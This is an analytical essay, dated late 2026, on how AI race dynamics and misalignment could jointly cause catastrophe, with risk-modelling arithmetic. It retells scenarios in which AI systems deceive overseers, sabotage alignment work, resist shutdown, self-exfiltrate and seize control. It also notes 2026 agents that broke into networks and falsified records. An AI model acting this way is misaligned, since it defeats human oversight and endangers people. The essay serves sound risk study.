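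The voluntary White House accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The companies did not agree on dates until 3 December. They promised to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). They will also "aim" to have board committees review their compliance by the end of January.

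| Restraint | Began | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | August | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest planned run | August | Ended on 28 August |
| OpenAI's pause for its most capable models | September | Ended on 1 October |
| OpenAI's stricter isolation and monitoring | August | No announced end; OpenAI tightened security again before training resumed |
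| Anthropic's delay of pre-training | November | In force until at least January |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Announced 30 November | In force as an experiment |
| White House accord | September | In force, but the first deadline is 31 December |

OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the strongest form of Tan's prediction, since a leading company did slow down after an incident and accepted a disadvantage. But its training stops were short, and the security measures have outlasted them. In the model of constant hazards, the measures are more valuable than the pauses. If every developer stopped for six weeks and then continued as before, the 30-year risk of catastrophic misalignment would fall only from 45.1% to 45.0%. If better safeguards cut the annual hazard from 2% to 1.8%, the risk would fall to 41.7%.

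Commercial pressure will make the measures harder to keep in place. cash.ch's *OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht* relays a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion in late November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target. On 2 December the company agreed to offer its Astra models to more developers through a SpaceX-owned coding tool, although The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections against misuse.

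Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay. He writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a joint slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. None of the restraints in the table binds a Chinese developer, so the events of 2026 can't show whether a warning would slow both sides at once.

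## Published scenarios that join rivalry and misalignment

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story of what might happen if the United States and China don't slow AI development together. It describes, month by month, how a race between the two countries leads American officials to keep using a misaligned AI system, whose successors kill almost everyone in 2030. Its five authors, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Because the story spells out every step, readers can remove the race or the misalignment and check whether the rest still follows, though the story can't show that its events are likely.

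### From a stolen model to a takeover

In the scenario "AI 2027", the leading American company is OpenBrain and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. By early 2027, OpenBrain's model Agent-2 has tripled the speed at which the company improves its algorithms. Chinese spies steal the model's weights in February. The US president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

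Agent-4 arrives in September. It is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but rewarded honesty only where OpenBrain could check it. Agent-4 ends up wanting mainly to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

Researchers notice that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks, as if it had been using its abilities to sabotage them. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts of deception and takeover, though the probes are prone to false alarms. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo, and the government sets up a joint oversight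 committee with the company. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, which wins officials' trust with excellent advice. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the president refuses because the United States is winning. In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. The generals set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. By the end of the year, the two countries' new factories make a million robots a month.

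In 2029, the two AIs propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace their systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The successor serves the two misaligned AIs, which made the bargain to avoid fighting each other, although both countries believe it will serve everyone. In 2030, when people stand in the way of its expansion, Consensus-1 kills them with biological weapons.

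In *AI 2027*, rivalry does the most harm by influencing the committee's vote on whether to pause. The scenario describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control, so the robot armies of 2028 make the takeover easier but don't decide it. The theft contributes indirectly by shrinking the lead over DeepCent, which was about six months in 2026. With that lead intact, the committee would have risked less by pausing. Peace comes too late to help because the AIs are writing its terms by 2029.

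Misuse plays no part in this ending. Agent-3-mini, a cheaper public model, could help amateurs make biological weapons, but its safeguards hold as long as it stays on OpenBrain's servers.

### The ending in which the committee slows down

A second ending of *AI 2027* starts with a 6–4 vote to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, brings in several dozen outside researchers and questions isolated copies separately. The copies contradict each other, which exposes their lies, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a replacement, Safer-1. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it reasons in readable English, so it can't plot without people noticing. It is also weaker than Agent-4, speeding up AI research 20-fold rather than 70-fold. By January 2028, researchers have used what they learned from it to build an aligned model, Safer-2.

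OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay. It recovers because the president has already given it most of the computing power of five other American companies, which leaves it with five times as much as DeepCent. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is still misaligned and secretly offers to betray China in return for resources in space. The American system, by now Safer-4, reports the offer accurately to the White House. The two systems again negotiate a treaty that contains a hidden bargain, but this time the stronger one is loyal to people, and humanity survives.

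This ending roughly tests whether the catastrophe depends on misalignment, because the race continues but the American system's loyalty is repaired. The catastrophe of the first ending doesn't happen. The test is rough because OpenBrain also gains computing power and researchers, and because the second ending was written to show how humans might stay in control, whereas the first followed what seemed most plausible to the authors. Other dangers remain after the repair, since the president still chooses to race for victory and China considers going to war.

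The rivalry with DeepCent was probably necessary for the takeover. Without it, those who wanted to keep using Agent-4 would have lost their main argument, and two changed votes would have reversed the result. Some commercial pressure to continue would have remained, however, because OpenBrain would still have had American competitors. The rivalry wasn't sufficient, since the committee in the second ending faces the same rival and votes the other way.

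Misuse is more explicit in the second ending, where some executives dream of making the AIs secretly loyal to them. Readable reasoning makes such loyalties much harder to hide, so it guards against a coup as well as misalignment. This makes it an exception to the tradeoff that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe.

### Failure without a decisive race

*What failure looks like* (Christiano 2019) describes a two-part failure in place of the usual picture of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. In the first part, machine learning makes society better at achieving what it can measure, such as a fall in reported crime, and worse at achieving what it really wants, such as safety. In the second part, training produces systems that seek influence because doing so helps them perform well. They behave usefully until society depends on them so heavily that it couldn't recover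 if many failed at once.

Christiano expects the final failure to come during a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems go wrong under the strain, which disrupts the conditions that others depend on, and the failures spread. Conflict is one of several possible triggers. An earthquake or a cyberattack a few years later might set off the same failures even if there were no war. If the systems weren't misaligned, many might still malfunction, but none would try to keep the influence it had gained, and people would have a better chance of repairing them.

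Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes scenarios in which humanity dies out without any single person, group or machine being the cause. In the "production web", companies automate one task after another until they trade mainly with each other and need no human workers or customers. They then use up resources that people need to live. Stopping one company doesn't help, because competitors take over its business. Critch calls such a process "agent-agnostic" because it continues regardless of which agents carry it out.

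The competition in this story is commercial, so conflict would play a part only if governments refused to regulate the companies for fear of falling behind a foreign rival. Readers disagree about whether the story requires misalignment. Some objected that an aligned company could be fully automated and just as efficient while still using its resources as its shareholders wished. A possible answer is that each system could serve its owners faithfully while together they ruined the resources everyone shares, as fishing fleets can empty a sea.

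Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give rivalry the smallest role. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they imagine an AI called Sable that hides its intentions during training, copies itself out of its developer's computers and recruits people to help it. It releases a virus that causes cancers, and people desperate for a cure give AI systems more computers and laboratories. Sable grows until it no longer needs people. The epidemic doesn't count as a separate route to catastrophe because Sable causes it.

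Competition makes the developers in this story rush, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone who built superintelligence with anything like present methods would lose control of it. By that argument, a company with no rivals would also lose control, only later. Rivalry matters more to the halt they propose, because states would have to agree to it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, advises against merely preparing for a later shutdown, because the danger may not become much clearer before it is too late.

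### A 2026 variation with more competitors

Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, changes the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in two main ways. OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 continues to play a part after OpenBrain discovers that it is misaligned. Veld also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, that the US government responds somewhat more competently, and that AI persuasion matters more. He keeps the original dates to make the comparison clearer, but with so many other changes, nobody can tell how much of the difference in outcome is due to the additional competitors.

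A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog describes the outcome as humanity keeping Earth while Agent-4 and the Chinese AI take the stars. If people on Earth really governed themselves, this would be an enormous loss but arguably not a catastrophe in the strict sense. The commenter, however, expects that people would only believe they were in control.

| Scenario | Where rivalry or conflict enters | Same catastrophe without it? | Same catastrophe without misalignment? |
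|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, first ending | Theft of the model, the vote to continue, the arms build-up | Probably not, if rivalry ended before the vote | No, though a war or coup might cause another |
| Veld | A race between states and among three close American companies | Unclear | No |
| Christiano | War as one possible shock | Yes, after some other shock | Probably not |
| Critch | Competition between companies | Yes, if companies still competed | Disputed |
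| Yudkowsky and Soares | Haste among developers | Yes, probably later | No |

### How hard alignment has to be for rivalry to matter

The scenarios disagree about rivalry largely because they disagree about how long it takes to repair a misaligned system. Suppose the repair takes T months, and developers allow L months for it in a race but P months without one. Rivalry is necessary for the catastrophe only if

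L < T ≤ P

In the first ending of *AI 2027*, the committee allows almost no time for repairs, and OpenBrain settles for quick fixes. In the second, the repair takes about three months, from October to January. Whether OpenBrain gets those three months could easily decide the outcome. If the repair took thirty years, as readers of Yudkowsky and Soares might fear, few developers would wait that long even in a peaceful world, and rivalry would only shorten the wait. If it took a week, developers would manage it even during a race. Rivalry therefore matters most when alignment is neither very easy nor very hard.

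Three months is an optimistic figure that depends on researchers being able to read the system's reasoning. In the first ending, Agent-4 reasons in strings of numbers that people can't follow. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that misalignment would be much easier to notice, and their story more hopeful, if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned mostly in honest English. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 left readable reasoning, which is a favourable sign. But being able to read an agent's reasoning doesn't mean researchers can fix the agent quickly, and another OpenAI model escaped its limits in September.

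Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026, the authors called for a deal between all major world powers to give researchers more time by spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo expects an AI takeover by default and gives odds of roughly 25–30% to a better future that includes international coordination and checks on hardware. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, a separate set of scenarios, also treats rivalry as increasing the danger of losing control, because rivalry encourages superficial shortcuts.

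### What the authors got right so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that quantitative measures of AI progress had moved at about 65% of the pace they predicted for 2025. That figure averages over categories such as computing power and revenue. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they think deserves less weight.

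Some of AI 2027's predictions were too high and others too low. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The AI Futures Project now thinks that, when it wrote the scenario, it overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. It told a reader that a METR study, which found that AI tools slowed programmers down, had not yet appeared at that time.

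At 65% of the predicted pace, the rapid improvement that the story places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which shifted the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved their forecasts slightly earlier. They have since stressed that 2027 was their most likely year when they published and that their median dates were somewhat later.

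These grades provide very little evidence about how rivalry and misalignment combine. Only one graded prediction directly measured rivalry, and it concerned American companies. In the story, OpenBrain led its domestic competitors by three to nine months, but the authors later put the real lead at zero to two months. Most of the misalignment claims they graded were already true when written. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* similarly argued that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

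In the story, China's leader commits fully to the race in mid-2026, merges the country's AI research and sends over 80% of new chips to one protected site. Rendall and colleagues found little public sign of an actual Chinese race to superintelligence, and Washington has loosened the chip controls that it tightens in the story. A secret programme might escape notice, but so far the rivalry in 2026 looks less intense than predicted.

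The misalignment looks closer to what the scenario describes. The agents in the 2026 incidents cheated and falsified records, much like Agent-3, which tries to impress its overseers but doesn't scheme against them. No agent comparable to Agent-4 is publicly known.

No real committee has yet faced the story's central decision. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, but it had clear evidence, since its agents had attacked another company. The officials in the story have only ambiguous evidence, and they must decide what to do about a much more capable system while a rival is two months behind.

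### Speed and simplified states

Critics have focused on the speed of progress. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timelines for *AI 2027*, predicted that AI would take about three times as long to surpass human programmers as the other forecasters expected. According to *AI 2027* itself, progress from an AI that is a capable research engineer to one that is better than humans at every task could plausibly be five times slower or faster than in the story.

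Speed also affects how much rivalry matters. When the committee votes, Agent-4 has made algorithmic research about 50 times faster, so two months of work equals more than eight years of ordinary progress. If AI had only doubled the pace, two months would equal four months of ordinary progress. A short pause would then set the United States back much less, and the argument about China would be weaker. A forecast that is wrong about speed can therefore be wrong about how rivalry and misalignment combine, even if it describes each of them correctly.

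The states in the story are also simpler than real ones. The story includes Chinese hawks and doves, an American opposition party and angry allies, but they have very little effect on events. A president, a Chinese leader and a ten-person committee make nearly all the important decisions. Real governments contain ministries, courts, armed services and companies that could block a reckless order, or carry one out without approval. For example, a commander might refuse to give weapons to an AI, or a regional official might hide a failed safety test. These complications could make a takeover harder or easier, so they are a reason to be less certain about the outcome rather than to dismiss the story.

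The authors can reply that their tabletop exercises tested many human decisions, and Veld's version replaces the single dominant company with three close competitors. But another reader on the AI Futures Project's blog thought Veld, too, exaggerated how willingly governments would hand over negotiations. An exercise has a similar weakness when its players can decide in an afternoon what a real government would argue about for months.

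### The conjunction fallacy

Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing while making it less likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

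Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. For any two events,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last factor is at most 1, so adding B can never raise the probability. An invasion of Poland would explain the break in relations, which makes the longer story easier to imagine. The stolen model in *AI 2027* may have a similar effect on readers who struggle to imagine why a committee would ignore its own safety team.

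A detailed scenario can be much less likely than the class of scenarios it belongs to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance of a tense AI race and, if it happens, a 50% chance that a dangerously misaligned system appears during it. If both happen, suppose there is a 50% chance that leaders keep using the system because of their rival and, if they do, a 50% chance that people permanently lose control. The probability of some scenario of this kind is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. If a story adds ten details, such as a theft in February or a secret bargain between two AIs, each with a 50% chance given everything before it, the probability of the whole story is about 0.01%, roughly a thousand times lower.

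A critic who quotes only the 0.01% makes the opposite mistake, because other scenarios in the same class add to the total probability. If the spies fail to steal Agent-2, DeepCent might still catch up by hiring researchers or finding better algorithms. If the probes detect nothing, a break-in might reveal the misalignment instead.

Kokotajlo and colleagues largely accept the point about detail. They call their task impossible, present the scenario as one of many possible futures and say they aren't attached to this particular version. They chose to be concrete because an abstract claim that a superintelligence would find some way to win leaves out the steps that need examining, and because a specific prediction lets others see later who was right. They also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

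This defence works only if evidence could also count against the whole class of scenarios. Otherwise, its supporters could drop every wrong detail and keep their conclusion. In stories like *AI 2027*, leaders keep using a suspect system because they fear a rival, and this shared step most needs evidence. If governments in a close race repeatedly stopped using their best systems on ambiguous evidence of misalignment, that would count against the whole class.

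## Estimating the size of the interaction

Stories like *AI 2027* describe how rivalry and misalignment could combine, but not how much risk the combination adds. Calculating that requires four estimates: the risk of catastrophe with partly misaligned systems and conflict together, with each alone, and with neither. No published study appears to contain all four. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, observes that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative. Researchers usually convey uncertainty by describing several scenarios instead of assigning probabilities.

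### Models of linked pathways

Chin maps six risks, including cyber offence, sudden loss of control and geopolitical risk. For each, Chin names a hazard (such as a model's capabilities), an event and a consequence, then draws the steps between them as a flowchart. The inputs are published arguments and Chin's own judgement. The scheme allows for feedback loops and for harm that arises between several agents, but it doesn't measure how much one risk changes another, and Chin didn't aim to calculate probabilities.

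Sienicki and Sienicki come closer to a formula. They score four pathways: autonomous misalignment, misuse, organizational failure and competitive deployment. The misalignment score, for example, depends on the system's capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic skill and degree of misalignment, and on how weak the safeguards are. A function called Φ then combines the four scores into one, which is not a probability. They describe Φ as a placeholder because a real version would need comparable scores and an account of how the pathways overlap, neither of which they supply.

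They also write down a score with explicit interaction terms:

score = σ(b₀ + Σ bᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ)

Each z is a factor such as autonomy or access, each bᵢⱼ measures how strongly two factors interact, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Sienicki and Sienicki have no data for setting the coefficients, and they warn that a positive bᵢⱼ doesn't guarantee a positive interaction in the score itself. Nor does a zero coefficient guarantee that the effects simply add. Suppose the scores were probabilities and matched the invented example, with risks of 1% with neither condition, 3% with misaligned systems and 4% with conflict. An analyst who set the interaction coefficient to zero would get a joint risk of 11.3%, although adding the two separate increases to the 1% baseline gives 6%.

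*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) presents a more elaborate map. Its team reviewed the literature, talked to experts and drew the main hypotheses and disagreements about advanced AI as a network, using software that can accept probabilities. An arrow from one hypothesis to another means that learning about the first changes the probability of the second, not necessarily that the first causes the second. In one failure mode described in *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, the leading AI project must be misaligned and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The project counts as misaligned if its AI is, or if the people who run it would use an obedient AI to cause a catastrophe. An OR gate therefore joins misalignment and misuse at that point in the graph, which on its own would make the contrast between them negative.

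Another failure mode comes from Christiano's account of many automated systems failing together. It requires both misaligned systems that seek influence and a society that depends on them. Christiano names war as a possible trigger, but the team does not list it as a condition. The team concedes that its logic is too binary and leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control.

Nobody has published an estimate of the interaction from the graph either. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes how the team planned to collect expert opinion. The first step was to have people sort cards with technical terms into groups, because experts who mean different things by a term can't usefully give probabilities for it. At the time of writing, the team had tried its methods only on its own members.

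A later thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, tries to speed up such work by extracting probabilistic models from texts. It uses Bayesian networks, in which each event has a table of its probability under every combination of its causes. For a catastrophe with two yes-or-no causes, the table has four entries, which are the probabilities needed to calculate the interaction contrast. But software can only extract what authors have written, and authors who discuss AI and war seldom give any of these probabilities.

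Other work suggests where an interaction might occur but does not estimate its size. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) traces causal links from existing AI systems to existential risks, mainly through shifts in power and weaker information security. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends similar causal maps for developers whose scenario analyses identify risks but neglect the connections between them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) says the most important missing tool is a way to model failures that are correlated across several AI systems.

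### What forecasters have estimated

An estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe given a great-power war would help measure the interaction, but such estimates are hard to find. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. Its estimate of the existential risk from war explicitly excludes cases where war wrecks international coordination and someone then deploys a dangerous AI system by mistake. Toby Ord's broader estimate includes such cases but doesn't give a separate figure for them. Some informal models compare risk with and without a war, but they treat new military technologies as a group. Models of accidental nuclear war compare crises with calm periods but leave out AI.

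Surveys more often ask about the total risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes how Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. Even unanimous agreement on a total would not have revealed an interaction. The invented example has a total risk of 4.0% and a contrast of 14 points, but the total would also be 4.0% if the four risks were 1%, 5%, 6% and 10%, which give a contrast of zero.

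Questions about one route at a time help more but still don't determine the size of the interaction. In the invented example, a well-informed forecaster would put the risk at 12% if there is a conflict and 2% if there isn't, and at 6.4% if partly misaligned systems are in use and 1.6% if they aren't. Every row of this table fits all four answers.

| Neither condition | Misaligned systems only | Conflict only | Both | Contrast |
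|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 4 points |
| 1% | 3% | 4% | 20% | 14 points |
| 2% | 2% | 0% | 24% | 24 points |

### A survey that fills all four cells

To estimate the contrast, researchers would have to ask about each cell directly. They would first fix a period, such as ten years, and define the two conditions clearly enough that everyone could later agree whether they held. "Conflict" might mean that two nuclear-armed states exchange fire or raise their nuclear alert levels against each other. Each respondent would then estimate the risk of catastrophe in each of the four situations, in random order and with everything else unchanged, and say how likely each situation is. Researchers would ask for the total risk separately and compare it with the total calculated from the other answers.

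They should also calculate each person's contrast before combining the answers. Suppose three experts give these risks, in the order of the table above: 1%, 3%, 4% and 20%; 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.6%; and 5%, 30%, 10% and 40%. Their contrasts are 14, 0 and 5 percentage points, so the median is 5. If the researchers took the median of each cell first, they would get a contrast of 14 and attribute the first expert's view to the group.

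The answers would be rough at best. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction afterwards, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for better forecasting, treats the choice of scoring rules as a separate problem. If each of the four answers is off by about 3 percentage points, independently of the others, the contrast is off by about 6, which would be enough to hide a real contrast of 2 or 3 points.

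Respondents may also contradict themselves. Someone whose four cells imply a total of 4.0% might put the total at 2% when asked directly. Researchers can point out the inconsistency, but the respondent may then change whichever number is easiest to change. The cell with both conditions is the most likely to be too high, since a war makes it easier to imagine how a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe. Respondents who read that a war has broken out may also infer that governments are generally reckless and raise their estimate, even though the question asks them to hold everything else fixed.

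Because the size of the interaction depends on the baseline, researchers should publish the four risks and let readers choose a baseline. They also have to define the absence of conflict, which could mean today's rivalry without a crisis or real friendship between the great powers. If respondents assume different definitions, their estimates aren't comparable.

Asking for more detail may not produce better estimates. When a critic wondered whether it would be better to ask experts directly about the final risk, the risk modeller Jakub Krys replied that experts at his workshops preferred narrow questions. He treats whether narrow estimates can be reliably combined into one as a separate question. The difficulty is greatest where experts disagree about causes as well as probabilities. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* includes new technologies and their effects on society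 among these cases, and suggests using conditional forecasts to make experts' vague models more precise.

Forecasters could practise on events that happen often enough to score, such as AI agents entering networks outside their scope and governments publicly blaming another state for these intrusions. They could estimate how often each will happen in months with and without an international crisis. Bad scores would be a strong reason to doubt that the same people can forecast a catastrophe, though good scores would not prove that they can.

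### Why the size matters for prevention

Suppose a survey did yield the invented figures. The table shows how total risk would change if governments could eliminate conflict, the deployment of partly misaligned systems, or both.

| Measure | Total risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | |
| Eliminate conflict | 2.0% | 2.0 points |
| Eliminate misaligned deployment | 1.6% | 2.4 points |
| Eliminate both | 1.0% | 3.0 points |

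The separate reductions add up to 4.4 points, more than the entire risk, because each includes the 1.4 points from the interaction. A peace negotiator and an alignment researcher could each truthfully claim credit for removing those 1.4 points, but funding both would remove them only once.

The value of a measure therefore depends on what else is being done. Eliminating conflict reduces the risk by 2.0 points by itself, but by only 0.6 if misaligned deployment has already ended. If one condition is much easier to prevent, it makes sense to start with that one, since preventing it also removes the joint risk. Suppose that, with the same money, a government could prevent either half of misaligned deployment, which would reduce the risk by 1.2 points, or a tenth of conflicts, which would reduce it by 0.2. It would do better to spend the money on misalignment, even though conflict contributes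 to most of the risk.

Efforts to prevent misaligned deployment and conflict might fail, which is a reason to pursue both. A programme with a 50% chance of eliminating misaligned deployment lowers the expected risk from 4.0% to 2.8%. Adding an independent effort with a 50% chance of ending conflict lowers it to about 2.2%. The second effort is worth more than it would be if the first were certain to succeed, because it also serves as a backup.

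A third option is to leave both conditions in place but break the link between them. If strict access limits kept military agents away from warning networks, and this removed the whole interaction, total risk would fall to 2.6%. Ending great-power rivalry or perfecting alignment would each reduce risk more, but limiting access might be far easier.

80,000 Hours discusses a similar choice between lowering international tension and working on specific dangers. Lowering tension would reduce several risks at once, including those from nuclear and biological weapons, so counting only its effect on AI risk undervalues it. There are more concrete proposals for addressing specific dangers, and fewer people work on them. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates that 13,000 people in the United States work on the relevant aspects of great-power war, compared with an earlier estimate of 400 people working on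 existential risks from AI. If those figures are roughly right, an additional person could probably achieve more by working on AI.

The advice changes if the interaction is protective. If the joint risk were only 2%, total risk would be 2.2%. Eliminating conflict alone would then reduce total risk by 0.2 percentage points and eliminating misaligned deployment alone would reduce it by 0.6, but doing both would reduce it by 1.2. Evaluating each measure separately would therefore understate its value as part of a pair.

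All these figures assume that a measure against one condition does not affect the other. Suppose one state threatens to bomb data centres that skip safety tests, and the threats halve the probability of misaligned deployment, from 0.5 to 0.25, but double the probability of conflict, from 0.2 to 0.4. If the two are still independent, the probability that both occur stays at 0.1, and total risk rises from 4.0% to 4.1%.

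A measure that makes conflict less likely can also make the remaining conflicts worse. 80,000 Hours cites the argument that nuclear arsenals make great-power wars less likely but raise the limit on how destructive they can be. If an AI arms build-up halved the probability of conflict but doubled the risk of catastrophe in any conflict that still occurred, whether or not the AI systems involved were misaligned, total risk would rise to 4.2%.
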